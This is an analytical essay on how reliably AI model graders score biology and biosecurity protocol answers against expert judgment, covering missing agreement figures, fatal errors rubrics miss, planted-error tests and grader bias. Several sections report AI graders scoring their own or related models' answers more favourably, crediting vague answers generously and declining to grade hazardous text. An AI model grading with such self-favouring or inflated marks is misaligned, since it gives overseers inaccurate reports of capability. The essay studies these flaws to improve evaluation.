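*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, is the largest rubric-based test in biology. It has 750 tasks with 19,020 rubric items, about 25 per task, written by 173 scientists. A response passes if it earns 70 percent of the points. To check the automated grading, independent experts scored a sample of responses with the same rubrics, and Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of scores. They say they report the correlation, mean absolute error and pass-fail agreement, but the paper contains none of these numbers and does not name the grader model.

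The paper contains a lot of other evidence of quality, which a reader could easily mistake for a check on the grader. A separate group of 453 reviewers, nearly all with doctorates, rated the tasks, and 96.6 percent of them agreed that the tasks were strong evaluation items. These ratings are good evidence about the questions, but they do not measure whether the grader marked the answers correctly.

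The missing figures matter for the benchmark's results. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6 percent of the points on average but passed only 36.1 percent of tasks. When a response scores near the pass mark, a grader that is a few points too generous can turn a fail into a pass. The mean absolute error alone would not show how often that happened, which is presumably why Liu and colleagues planned to report pass-fail agreement as well.

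World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, raises a similar problem. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5's results describes the rubric but does not name the grader or compare it with experts. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, plus or minus 0.6, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 percent, plus or minus 1.0, on the questions it did not refuse. Repeated runs keep those margins small but don't remove any bias the grader has towards one model, and grading GPT-5.4 four points more leniently would account for the whole gap.

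The test also has several versions. SecureBio used 96 questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), from OpenAI, describes 70, and Zhang and colleagues gave novices 20 tasks with up to five parts each. If one group validated its grader, the result would not necessarily hold for the others, because they may use different grader models and instructions.

The OpenAI paper names GPT-4o with a custom prompt as the grader for one of its other tests, a set of short-answer questions. It also describes a troubleshooting test built from 52 laboratory protocols. Experts introduced a mistake into each protocol, described what would happen, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve biologists with doctorates then answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores. This expert baseline measures how well people answer the questions,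 but validating a grader requires experts to mark answers. The description of these tests includes no figure for agreement between experts' marks and a grader's.

Zhang and colleagues also used Long-Form Virology, a six-part design task. They explain how they scored it but not whether people or a model applied the rubric, and they give no agreement figure. They do disclose that the instructions for human participants mistakenly left out a section that accounted for three of the ten rubric items in the last part, so they scored people on the other seven items and models on all ten. With these different rubrics, even a perfect grader would give 71 percent to a person who met five items and 50 percent to a model that met only the same five.

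The mistake does not affect the comparison between novices with and without AI models, since both groups had the same instructions. The study's main finding, that access to models greatly improved novices' accuracy, also does not depend much on a grader. Three of the study's eight benchmarks asked participants to pick every true statement from a list, and a fourth, LAB-Bench, was ordinary multiple choice.

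BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find and correct a mistake in a common laboratory protocol. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench*, a leaderboard page, describes the test as model-graded but gives no comparison with experts. Grading these answers should be easier than grading a whole protocol, because the grader only has to check whether the answer identifies one known mistake. Grading could still go wrong if an answer lists ten possible mistakes and one happens to be right.

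*BenchBench-Protocol*, whose tasks come from 96 published protocols, compared its grader with another model, which doesn't replace a comparison with experts.

### Facts in the text and protocols that work

Most of these studies measured whether the grader and the experts found the same things in an answer. Evidence of agreement on whether the protocol would work is scarcer. BioTAQ's scoring guides cover conceptual accuracy, experimental design and clarity of explanation, so the error of 0.120 mostly concerns the content of answers. The UK institute's ladder is meant to model the chance of success, but the experts applied it as written rather than judging that chance themselves.

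An expert and an autograder could agree on every item of one published LifeSciBench rubric and both pass a plan that doesn't work. The task is to plan a Golden Gate assembly, a routine cloning method in which an enzyme cuts DNA fragments so that each end has a short single-stranded overhang. Two fragments join only if their overhangs match. The plan has to link three fragments and insert them into a plasmid. The rubric gives 10 points for naming the overhangs and 30 for each fragment's primers, short pieces of DNA that define its ends, for a total of 100. An answer with a wrong overhang in one primer loses six points. If it also loses the 2.5 points for naming that overhang, it still scores 91.5, far above the pass mark of 70, but the fragment would not join its neighbour and the assembly would fail.

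A rubric can also understate how useful an answer would be to a skilled person, though perhaps not to a novice. For example, an answer about bacterial transformation may lose points for not telling the reader to use sterile tubes, which any trained biologist would do anyway.

Even if a rubric does identify the essential steps, good agreement on total scores doesn't guarantee good agreement on those steps. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted items, five of them essential, and the autograder marks each item wrongly 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average it makes 1.25 wrong marks per answer, so its total is off by no more than five percentage points on average, which most evaluators would consider excellent. The chance that it gets at least one of the five essential items wrong is

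1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or nearly one answer in four. An evaluator who wants to know whether protocols would work should therefore publish agreement on the essential items separately.

TwistDNA comes closest to measuring success directly, because its 0-to-6 scale records how far an AI agent got in ordering a DNA sequence. GPT-4.1's error was also much lower on TwistDNA than on BioTAQ, probably because the log contains the outcome. If the agent placed the order, the grader only has to find the entry in the log, whereas grading a written protocol requires predicting what would happen if somebody followed it.

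*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a randomised trial in which novices carried out biological work in a laboratory, some with help from language models. It found a gap between models' results on written tests and what novices achieved at the bench. This is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of practical help, but it does not measure grader error, because a novice can ruin an experiment even with a correct protocol. Using experienced biologists could hide errors in the protocol, since they might notice a wrong temperature and fix it. To test the grader, a skilled person would have to follow each protocol literally, including the parts that look wrong, and record whether it worked. For bacterial transformation, that takes about two days and costs little. None of the results in the table at the start of this section come from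 such an experiment.

### Medicine, dietetics and mental health

There are larger comparisons in medicine. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *HealthBench*, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, used GPT-4.1 to mark rubric items written by physicians. They compared its marks with physicians' marks on general items that apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1's macro F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for items met and items not met, was about 0.71. Random guessing would score at most 0.5. A score of 0.71 is unimpressive on its own, but physicians also often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

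Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. They asked both language models and specialists in dietetics and mental health which of two model-written answers was better. The models agreed with the specialists 68 percent of the time in dietetics and 64 percent in mental health. If each answer in a pair was equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and these figures would correspond to kappas of 0.36 and 0.28. Dev and colleagues cite the study as evidence that model graders match experts poorly in specialised fields.

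The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the graders had different tasks. A grader choosing the better of two answers about diet has to know what good dietary advice is and decide which faults matter most. A HealthBench grader decides whether a specific statement about an answer is true. The rubric already contains much of the expertise, as does the detailed scoring guide for a long-form biology question. HealthBench is therefore the more relevant comparison for questions in that format. The weaker agreement in dietetics and mental health is a reason to be cautious about asking a model for its overall opinion of a protocol.

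*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Špendl and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with teaching assistants on written assignments in a university bioinformatics course. With good rubrics and examples of graded answers, the models did about as well as the assistants. But the questions covered material the course had just taught, and matching a teaching assistant is easier than matching a specialist.

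### Applying these results to hazardous biology

AI graders' ability to recognise a rubric item in different words probably carries over to hazardous biology questions. Graders did this reasonably well in medicine, and RAND's questions are already close to hazardous ones, since they concern common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make proxies for biological threats. Nothing in the published results suggests that a grader loses this ability when the organism changes, provided that the rubric gives the specific temperature, reagent or strain and the model is willing to grade the text.

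The numbers apply less well to biology. Physicians can reasonably disagree about whether a reply should have asked the patient another question, so a grader with a macro F1 of 0.71 may be doing as well as anyone could. Qualified biologists ought to agree more often on whether an experiment would work, and if they do, an autograder with the same score would perform much worse than they do.

In answers as long as the petunia ones, the grader also has to connect details that may be pages apart, which studies of short answers don't test. For example, an answer might list kanamycin plates in its materials and then use ampicillin plates in step 14.

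When a question tests rare knowledge, must-not-have rubric items can be harder to grade than must-have items. To mark a must-have item, the grader looks for something the rubric describes. But a wrong claim can take many forms, and the grader may need to understand the biology to see that an unfamiliar sentence makes the forbidden mistake. World Class Bio uses both types of item on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so it would be especially useful to know the level of agreement on its must-not-have items.

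If OpenAI published the agreement figures for LifeSciBench, those figures would fill part of the gap, since the benchmark covers many fields and its responses come from recent models. But Liu and colleagues excluded or restricted material that could create biological safety risks if it spread, so the most hazardous topics are probably missing from the expert sample.

For now, an evaluator starting on a new set of hazardous questions has very little idea how the autograder will do, because the published results are compatible with a grader whose passes are nearly all correct and with one whose passes are mostly wrong. Even a small check is therefore worthwhile. Suppose experts read 20 randomly chosen answers that the autograder passed, and the evaluator rejects the grader if more than five are wrong. A grader whose passes are wrong half the time would get through this check only about 2 percent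 of the time, and one whose passes are wrong 10 percent of the time would fail it only about 1 percent of the time. At five minutes an answer, the check would take one expert less than two hours, though protocols as long as the petunia answers would take considerably longer. The check doesn't measure how often the autograder wrongly fails answers, and it can't distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 20. But it would probably have caught the problem with the petunia answers before anyone reported that 86 percent of them were feasible.

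## Errors that make a protocol unworkable and that model graders miss

A single timing error can ruin a protocol that is otherwise correct. Suppose an answer meets nine of the ten items in a rubric for bacterial transformation, from thawing the cells on ice to explaining which colonies to pick, but keeps the cells at 42 °C for 45 minutes instead of 45 seconds. Competent cells are fragile, and few or none would survive that treatment to form colonies.

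A careful grader gives this answer nine out of ten, well above a pass mark of 70 percent. If the rubric item reads "heat-shocks the cells at 42 °C", with no time, the answer earns ten, even from an expert who keeps to the rubric. If the rubric does include the time, the autograder might match the number 45, overlook the unit, and give a point that the expert withholds. Only that misreading would show up as a disagreement between the autograder and the expert.

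The steps of a protocol depend on one another, so adding up points suits a protocol less well than a school essay, where one weak paragraph leaves the others intact. If a model gets each of ten essential steps right 95 percent of the time, independently, its average score is 95 percent, but only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of its protocols have no fatal mistake.

Finer scales can dilute a mistake further. In *BioMARS 2.0*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored protocols that an AI system had written for a robotic laboratory. On their 100-point scale, one accuracy defect lowers the score by at most 4 points, so an otherwise perfect answer with the 45-minute heat shock could score 96. An evaluator who read that as the protocol's chance of success would be badly misled. The researchers used the scale to compare two ways of generating protocols, and a person had to approve any protocol before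 laboratory use.

### Why the mistake gets through

A grader confined to the rubric can penalise a mistake only if the rubric's author foresaw it. Rubrics mostly list what a good answer contains, so a grader can miss a wrong quantity or order when every step is present. Steps can also be inconsistent with each other. For example, an answer might prepare recovery medium for four tubes and later use it for ten. Each step is fine alone, so a grader that checks one item at a time may miss the mismatch.

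A missing control can be harder to notice because the experiment may appear to work. If a student's kanamycin has lost its strength, cells without the plasmid also form colonies. Without a control plate of cells that received no plasmid, the student mistakes these colonies for a success.

Biologists also seldom write down everything that makes a protocol work. Rough pipetting can kill competent cells, but someone who has handled them for years may not think to put "flick the tube to mix" in a rubric. According to *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a post by Benchling, the software company behind *BenchBench-Protocol*, scientists get a published protocol working in their own laboratory by trial and error, swapping reagents, adjusting for different instruments, and tuning incubation times and concentrations. A rubric based on the published protocol leaves out those adjustments, so an answer that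 repeats the published protocol can earn full marks and still fail on the first attempt.

A reference answer covers only one method. If it uses heat shock, the grader can check an answer's 45 minutes against the reference's 45 seconds. If the answer uses electroporation instead, the reference contains no voltage to compare, so a grader that accepts the method may also accept a voltage that kills the cells.

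Finally, the grader may repeat the answering model's mistake, since both models were trained on much the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch found such shared errors among graders. An exact value in the rubric protects against these errors, but without one, the grader may have less information than the model it is grading. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, for example, the answering models could search the internet but the grader could not.

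### Whether models can find a mistake when asked

If the rubric doesn't cover a mistake, the grader has to find it unaided. BioLP-bench tests that skill on 11 common techniques, including PCR, a method for copying DNA, and requires the model to ignore harmless changes. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 12.5 and 25.0 percent, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest. LLM Stats lists 37.0 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a score reported by its developer, xAI. All five models date from 2025, so these scores are a weak guide to current graders. Newer scores also call for caution, because the benchmark is public and OpenAI has already used it as training data in one experiment.

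OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench covers mistakes that depend on hands-on knowledge, such as poor technique in breaking up tissue. The 80th percentile of expert scores was only 36.4 percent, and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored lower.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology. The model beat the expert baseline on long-form questions that an autograder marked against detailed rubrics. But it was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training on protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors. The rubrics may have given credit for content without testing whether the protocols would work. The difference in results could also have other explanations, since the two tasks differ and the expert baseline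 on the long-form questions was only about 20 percent.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. *LabCompiler* planted one error in each of 2,000 protocols and asked models to name the type of error and repair it. The table shows the percentage of errors that each of two leading models classified correctly.

| Planted error | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical step deleted | No quenching step before a wash | 79.6 | 78.4 |
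| Wrong parameter or reagent | Incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 72.6 | 79.4 |
| Conflict between steps | Reagents measured for the wrong number of samples | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount" instead of 500 µL | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Random guessing among the four types would be right 25 percent of the time. Both models were much weaker on conflicts between steps than on deleted steps, so they may be unreliable at grading answers that run to several pages. *BioProBench*, a collection of 27,000 protocols and more than 550,000 test questions, similarly found that ten leading models struggled with strict logic and precise measurements. Naming an error was also easier than fixing it. Claude Opus 5 recognised most deletions, but its repairs scored only 38.9 out of 100.

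Every protocol in that *LabCompiler* test contained an error, so the test would not penalize a model for flagging every protocol. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also measured false alarms, using a test set of 2,649 short protocols, of which 1,304 contain at least one error. The researchers compared general models with BioPRM, a small model they had trained to check protocols.

| Checker | Faulty protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged |
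|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 5% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% |

GPT-6-luna missed a quarter of the faulty protocols and flagged errors in more than two in five of the sound ones. When asked to locate the faulty steps, it found 57 percent of them. Neither it nor Claude Sonnet 5 is its developer's strongest model, so a stronger one might do better. Different standards may also explain some of the flags on sound protocols. Shao and colleagues do not count an omitted optional detail as an error, but a model asked to look for errors may well flag one.

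BioPRM outperformed the commercial models, but the comparison is not exact. The published precision figures imply that about 43 percent of the protocols the commercial models were tested on were faulty, compared with 49 percent in the full test. BioPRM also trained on some 22,000 protocols whose errors the researchers had constructed in the same way as those in the test, so it may do worse on natural mistakes. Even with this training, it correctly diagnosed only 49 percent of unmet prerequisites, meaning steps that rely on something no earlier step has provided. One example is spreading transformed cells on kanamycin before they have had time to make the protein that protects them.

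In all these tests, the model is told to look for a mistake, whereas an autograder works through a rubric. The autograder's miss rate could be higher, because nothing directs it to look for mistakes, or much lower, because the rubric may contain the correct value.

### Planting errors in sound answers

An evaluator can measure that miss rate by planting errors in answers to the evaluator's own questions.

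1. Collect answers that experts judge workable and that the autograder passes.
2. Copy each answer and make one fatal change, keeping the length and style the same. Include wrong quantities and units, reversed steps, deleted steps and conflicts between steps. Some changes should affect a rubric item and others should fall outside the rubric.
3. Make a second copy with a harmless change, such as a heat shock of 50 seconds instead of 45.
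4. Ask a biologist who did not make the changes to confirm which ones are fatal.
5. Shuffle the copies and have the autograder mark them with its usual instructions, which don't mention planted errors.

Suppose an evaluator does this with 60 answers and gets the following invented results.

| Copies | Autograder withholds credit for the change | Verdict becomes a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with a fatal change | 39 | 24 |
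| 60 with a harmless change | 6 | 3 |

The autograder failed 40 percent of the fatally flawed copies, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. It took off points for the mistake in another 15 copies, but too few to bring the answer below the pass mark. Changing the scoring rule would correct those 15 without a better grader. It gave the remaining 21 full credit, so the evaluator has to find out whether the rubric had no item covering the mistake or the autograder misread the answer. The harmless copies show how often the verdict changes for no good reason. Without them, a grader that fails answers at random would seem to be catching errors.

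Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that people and models make naturally. *LabCompiler* allows a comparison because it also includes the natural errors from the iGEM student teams. Neither kind was clearly easier for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It named the type of 50.8 percent of the planted errors and 43.6 percent of the natural ones, but its repairs of the natural ones scored slightly higher (39.5 compared with 35.9).

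The answering model's own errors could be harder for an autograder to detect than planted ones, especially if the two models are similar. A model asked to plant an error will probably produce one it can detect, so the test will leave out the errors it can't. Biologists should therefore write some of the planted errors, ideally based on mistakes they have found in real answers.

This test is best done on harmless protocols. Correct answers to hazardous questions are the most dangerous texts an evaluator could collect, and a list of changes that make those protocols fail would be a troubleshooting guide. With a harmless protocol, someone can also run both versions to confirm that the original works and the altered one doesn't.

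### What experts and laboratories have found

The UK institute's small check of petunia answers is still the clearest published case of an autograder passing answers that experts then marked down. Shao and colleagues report rates based on far more protocols, but those rates are for models that searched for errors without a rubric.

Other evidence is qualitative. *BenchBench-Protocol* reports, from an informal analysis of failures, that models do worse on tasks that require unwritten knowledge or a sense of what an expert would try first. This is plausible and suggests that graders may have the same weakness, but none of these studies measured how often a rubric-based autograder passes a protocol that contains a confirmed fatal error.

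Laboratory evidence is even scarcer. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) reported that SecureBio had done laboratory validation of some protocols written by AI agents. Cai did not say how many protocols SecureBio tried, how many worked, or how they had scored on paper. The result is evidence that models can write workable protocols, but it can't show whether a high grade predicts success. Qiu and colleagues graded protocol texts and ran robotic cell-culture experiments in the same project, but these were separate studies, so the experiments did not test the grades. *LabCompiler* and *BenchBench-Protocol* include no laboratory outcomes.

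In a small but useful check, an experienced technician could follow 20 transformation protocols that the autograder passed and ten that it failed, exactly as written, with the same batch of cells and plasmid. Each day the technician would also run a protocol known to work. If that one produced no colonies, the cells or plates would be at fault and the day's results would not count. Counting colonies would distinguish a protocol that fails completely from one that gives a tenth of the usual yield. Any of the ten protocols failed by the autograder that worked in the lab would be a false fail.

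### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mark some rubric items as essential and fail any answer that misses one. This would catch the 45-minute heat shock if the item states the time. However, a single grading mistake could then fail a sound answer. If there are five essential items and the autograder wrongly marks each as missed 3 percent of the time, about 14 percent of sound answers would fail (1 − 0.97⁵). Evaluators should therefore report the total score and the verdict on essential items separately, so readers can see which one changed.

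Another option is a separate feasibility pass. After marking the answer against the rubric, a model rereads it without the rubric and identifies any step at which a skilled person following the text exactly would fail. The nearest evidence comes from *LabCompiler*, which compared a single attempt at diagnosis and repair with a loop that checked each repair and tried again. On 400 protocols, the loop raised the average repair score from 40.9 to 47.0. Scores rose by 10.4 points for conflicts between steps but only 1.7 for deleted steps. A likely reason is that the model can compare two conflicting steps but can't reread a step that is missing.

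Records of past mistakes helped more with diagnosis. When *LabCompiler* could consult lessons from 400 earlier cases, the share of planted errors whose type it named rose from 66.9 to 77.6 percent, and from 54.4 to 76.8 percent on the iGEM protocols. An evaluator could similarly give the feasibility pass a list of fatal errors that experts found in earlier answers, as long as those answers stay out of the final test.

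The false alarms in Shao and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to let a feasibility pass fail answers by itself. It is more useful for choosing which high-scoring answers experts should read. Suppose 100 answers have passed the rubric and 20 of them contain a fatal error. At GPT-6-luna's rates, the feasibility pass would flag 49 answers, including 15 of the 20 flawed ones. Experts who read 49 answers at random would find about ten. At BioPRM's rates, the pass would flag 23 answers, 16 of them flawed. In either case, experts should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers to look for fatal errors the pass missed.

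Ordinary software can do some checks more reliably than a language model. A script can confirm that volumes add up, that the DNA ends in a cloning plan match, or that a heat shock lasts less than two minutes. A simulator for laboratory robots can also detect that a robot arm cannot reach a plate, but not that the cells on the plate are dead. *LabCompiler* warns that valid code may still carry out an invalid experiment. Internet search would let the grader look up an unfamiliar value, but searching for details of a hazardous protocol could send sensitive text to an outside company.

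Stricter grading also fails more methods that are unusual but sound. Shao and colleagues note that a difference from a reference protocol does not prove an error when legitimate alternatives exist, and the adjustments Benchling describes would all look like departures from the published text. Whether a departure is fatal can depend on a detail elsewhere in the answer. Skipping the recovery hour can ruin a transformation that uses kanamycin, but with ampicillin, another common antibiotic, many laboratories spread the cells immediately and still get colonies. If a rubric written for kanamycin lists the recovery hour as essential, reusing it for an ampicillin plasmid would wrongly fail protocols that skip this step. Evaluators can measure this effect by adding sound but unusual protocols to the planted-error test and counting how many the autograder fails before and after each remedy.

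## Bias, refusal and drift in model graders

An autograder can also make errors that have little to do with whether a protocol works. It may mark every answer generously, reward long answers, favour models related to it, or decline to grade. Unlike random errors, which mostly cancel out over hundreds of answers, these errors remain and can change which model looks more capable.

### Generous and harsh graders

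Deng and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 marked school science answers more leniently than people did, often calling irrelevant answers partially correct. They saw one cause when they replaced students' answers with fixed text, such as the single word "solution". The model rejected more than 90 percent of these replacements, but in some of the other cases it worked out a justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it. Similarly, if a rubric for a protocol asks for agar containing kanamycin and the answer says only "selective plates", the grader may credit the answer as if it had named the antibiotic.

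Other graders are harsh. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other seven models did.

Signed bias against expert grades shows whether a grader is too lenient or too harsh. It is best calculated separately for weak, middling and strong answers, because a grader that gives poor answers undeserved credit may be accurate on good ones. Subtracting the average bias from every score would then score the good answers too low.

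### Long and confident answers

When a rubric lists only things an answer should contain, each extra sentence is another chance to match an item, and irrelevant text loses no points. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length moved it up 1.31 places among the eight and added 0.59 rubric points, after allowing for the question, grader, answering model and order of presentation. Some of that preference for length may be reasonable, since completeness was one of the five criteria. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show how much of the effect is error. The preference is harder to justify in an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), cited by Ansari and colleagues, where long medical answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

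There is less evidence on how confident wording affects grading. When Deng and colleagues replaced answers with bare claims that the answer was good, the grader rejected most of them but occasionally gave partial credit. The test was crude, and a protocol that firmly states a wrong temperature would probably get credit more often.

An evaluator can test for both preferences by rewriting answers that experts have already graded. One copy says the same thing at twice the length, and another removes every "probably". A biologist confirms that the content hasn't changed. Any rise in the average score is then bias. Checking only whether long answers score higher isn't enough, because experts may also prefer them for good reasons.

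### Preference for related models

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them, and that the two tendencies were correlated. Much of the later research addresses the objection that a model's own answer may really be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much differences in answer quality can distort measures of a grader's bias toward its own model family. Four older families of open-weight models chose between pairs of answers, and no model judged its own answers. The natural measure compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for other families. On that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi not at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and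 Yi's the worst. When the researchers compared different graders' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 points more support than the other graders gave it. The figures for all four families were between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model often chooses its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and that it might have chosen anyone's wrong answer. They repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, including Panickssery's, and added a control in which another model's wrong answer replaced the grader's own. Llama 3.1 8B had given its own inferior answers a 39.1 percent chance of winning, but only 6.8 points remained after subtracting the control. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The bias toward a model's own answers is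 therefore real in some models but much smaller than the early papers suggested.

Most research on self-preference concerns choices between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies graders that mark rubric items, as most biology autograders do. It measures how often a grader wrongly credits items that its own answer fails, divided by the same rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 marked 97 percent of all items correctly, so this high ratio reflects a small number of errors. When questions were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so hard questions don't fully explain it.

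On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of other models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers nearly 11 points higher, and the Llama models showed no clear bias toward their own. The bias was stronger on negative items, which describe something an answer must avoid, so it is a concern for the must-not-have criteria in World Class Bio.

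Ansari and colleagues provide the most recent figures. The table shows five of their eight graders. The first column of numbers shows how many places higher each grader ranked its own answer than the other seven graders ranked it.

| Grader | Places gained by own answer | Score given to own answer, compared with other graders | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
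| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The average across all eight graders was 1.22 places. The other graders also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first, so it would be misleading to call it the most biased from the last column alone. GPT-5.6 Terra is a strict grader but still ranks its own answers highly, so its scores alone make its bias look small. The study can't rule out that a grader is sometimes right about its own answer and the other seven are wrong, which is another reason to want the physicians' grades.

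Hiding the names of the answering models does not remove graders' preference for answers from their own model family. The graders in the table didn't have the names, and when the researchers revealed them in a separate test, the preference fell by about 8 percent. The preference is more likely to come from the familiarity of the text than from favoring the family itself. Awuni and colleagues found that graders assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in answers from their own family as in answers from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61 percent, though this is a correlation and doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

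In a biosecurity test, a bias of a few points matters most when two models' scores are close or a score is near a threshold. Bias is a particular risk when a developer uses one of its models to grade another, as OpenAI has done. Developers can check for it by having experts and a grader from a different model family mark the same answers from several models. Combining graders from different families also helps, but Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five reduced the bias without removing it.

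### Sensitivity to wording and repeated runs

Small changes in the wording of grading instructions can affect a grader's scores because phrases such as "adequately described" set no exact threshold. In Dev and colleagues' test of DNA ordering by AI agents, having a model rewrite the grading instructions raised GPT-4o's error from 0.045 to 0.141 of the scale, but GPT-4.1 mini's error hardly changed. Instructions that work well for one grader may work poorly for another, so each new grader needs its own test.

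The wording of the answer also matters. Deng and colleagues found that paraphrasing students' answers made little difference, but swapping individual words for synonyms reduced grading accuracy more than typing errors did. Some swaps changed the meaning, so the grader was not always at fault. This happens easily in biology, where changing "competent cells" to "capable cells" loses the technical meaning. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, also found that the consistency of safety graders varied with the criterion, the language and the style of the text.

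To measure how much a model grader's scores depend on the wording of its instructions, an evaluator can write three or four versions that a biologist considers equivalent and have the model grade the same answers with each. Repeating the grading with unchanged instructions shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs.

That ordinary variation matters for single answers but very little for averages. In Lin's study, the cheapest grader's scores typically varied by 0.08 of full marks, which could easily move an answer across a pass mark. Over 960 answers, however, independent errors of that size would add an uncertainty of only 0.08/√960, or less than 0.003, to the average.

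### Separating grader effects from answer quality

These biases are hard to tell apart when they occur together. A model may get high scores because it is better, because the grader scores leniently, because its answers are long, or because it is related to the grader. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes estimating these effects together in a regression.

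Suppose that experts and two autograders mark the same answers from two models, A and B, out of 10. The averages are invented.

| Grader | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Autograder from A's family | 7.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Autograder from B's family | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |

Both autograders score answers higher than the experts do, by 0.6 and 0.5 points on average, and each is more lenient towards the model from its own family. The experts score model A one point above model B. The autograder from A's family puts that gap at 1.8 points, and the one from B's family puts it at 0.4.

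The regression makes the same comparison but also estimates the uncertainty. For each grade it calculates a hidden quality score

φ = β₀ + *grader* + *model* + (*grader* × *model*)

where β₀ is the overall average, *grader* is how generous the grader is, *model* is how good the answering model is, and the last term is any extra generosity of that grader towards that model. Evaluators can add a term for each question, a term for how each grader treats each question, and a slope for how strongly each grader rewards length.

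Because marks out of 10 are ordered categories and the steps between them may not be equal, the regression also estimates a cutpoint *cⱼ* above each mark *j*. The chance of a mark of *j* or lower is then given by

logit P(mark ≤ *j*) = *cⱼ* − φ

where logit *P* is the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*). For example, suppose that experts would give an answer 5 or less half the time. For an autograder whose *grader* term is one unit higher than the experts', the chance falls to 1/(1 + *e*), or 27 percent. A generous grader thus moves many answers across a pass mark when their quality is near it, and few when it isn't.

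The method is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as those within 0.18 units of zero. If an autograder's whole range falls inside that band, the evaluator can treat the autograder as equivalent to the experts in average strictness. With several experts and several autograders, the regression can treat them as two groups, which makes the estimates more stable for people who graded only a few answers.

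The regression can also show why agreement is low. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha between people and autograders was below zero, but it rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in strictness, which are much easier to fix than disagreements about which answers are good.

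All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover effects of this kind but not how large the effects are in biology. No regression can separate the grader's effect from the model's if the autograder marks only model A and the experts mark only model B. Without expert grades, the table above would show that the two autograders differ by 1.4 points in how far they favour A, but not which of them is wrong. In the simulated test for self-preference, the ranges for the key effects partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need more data. With 48 answers, an evaluator should probably estimate only general generosity and perhaps length. The regression also can't detect a feasibility error that the experts missed.

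### When the grader refuses

Developers train most public models to decline requests for dangerous information, and some add a separate filter that blocks such text. A grader with this training may respond to the hazardous content instead of grading the answer.

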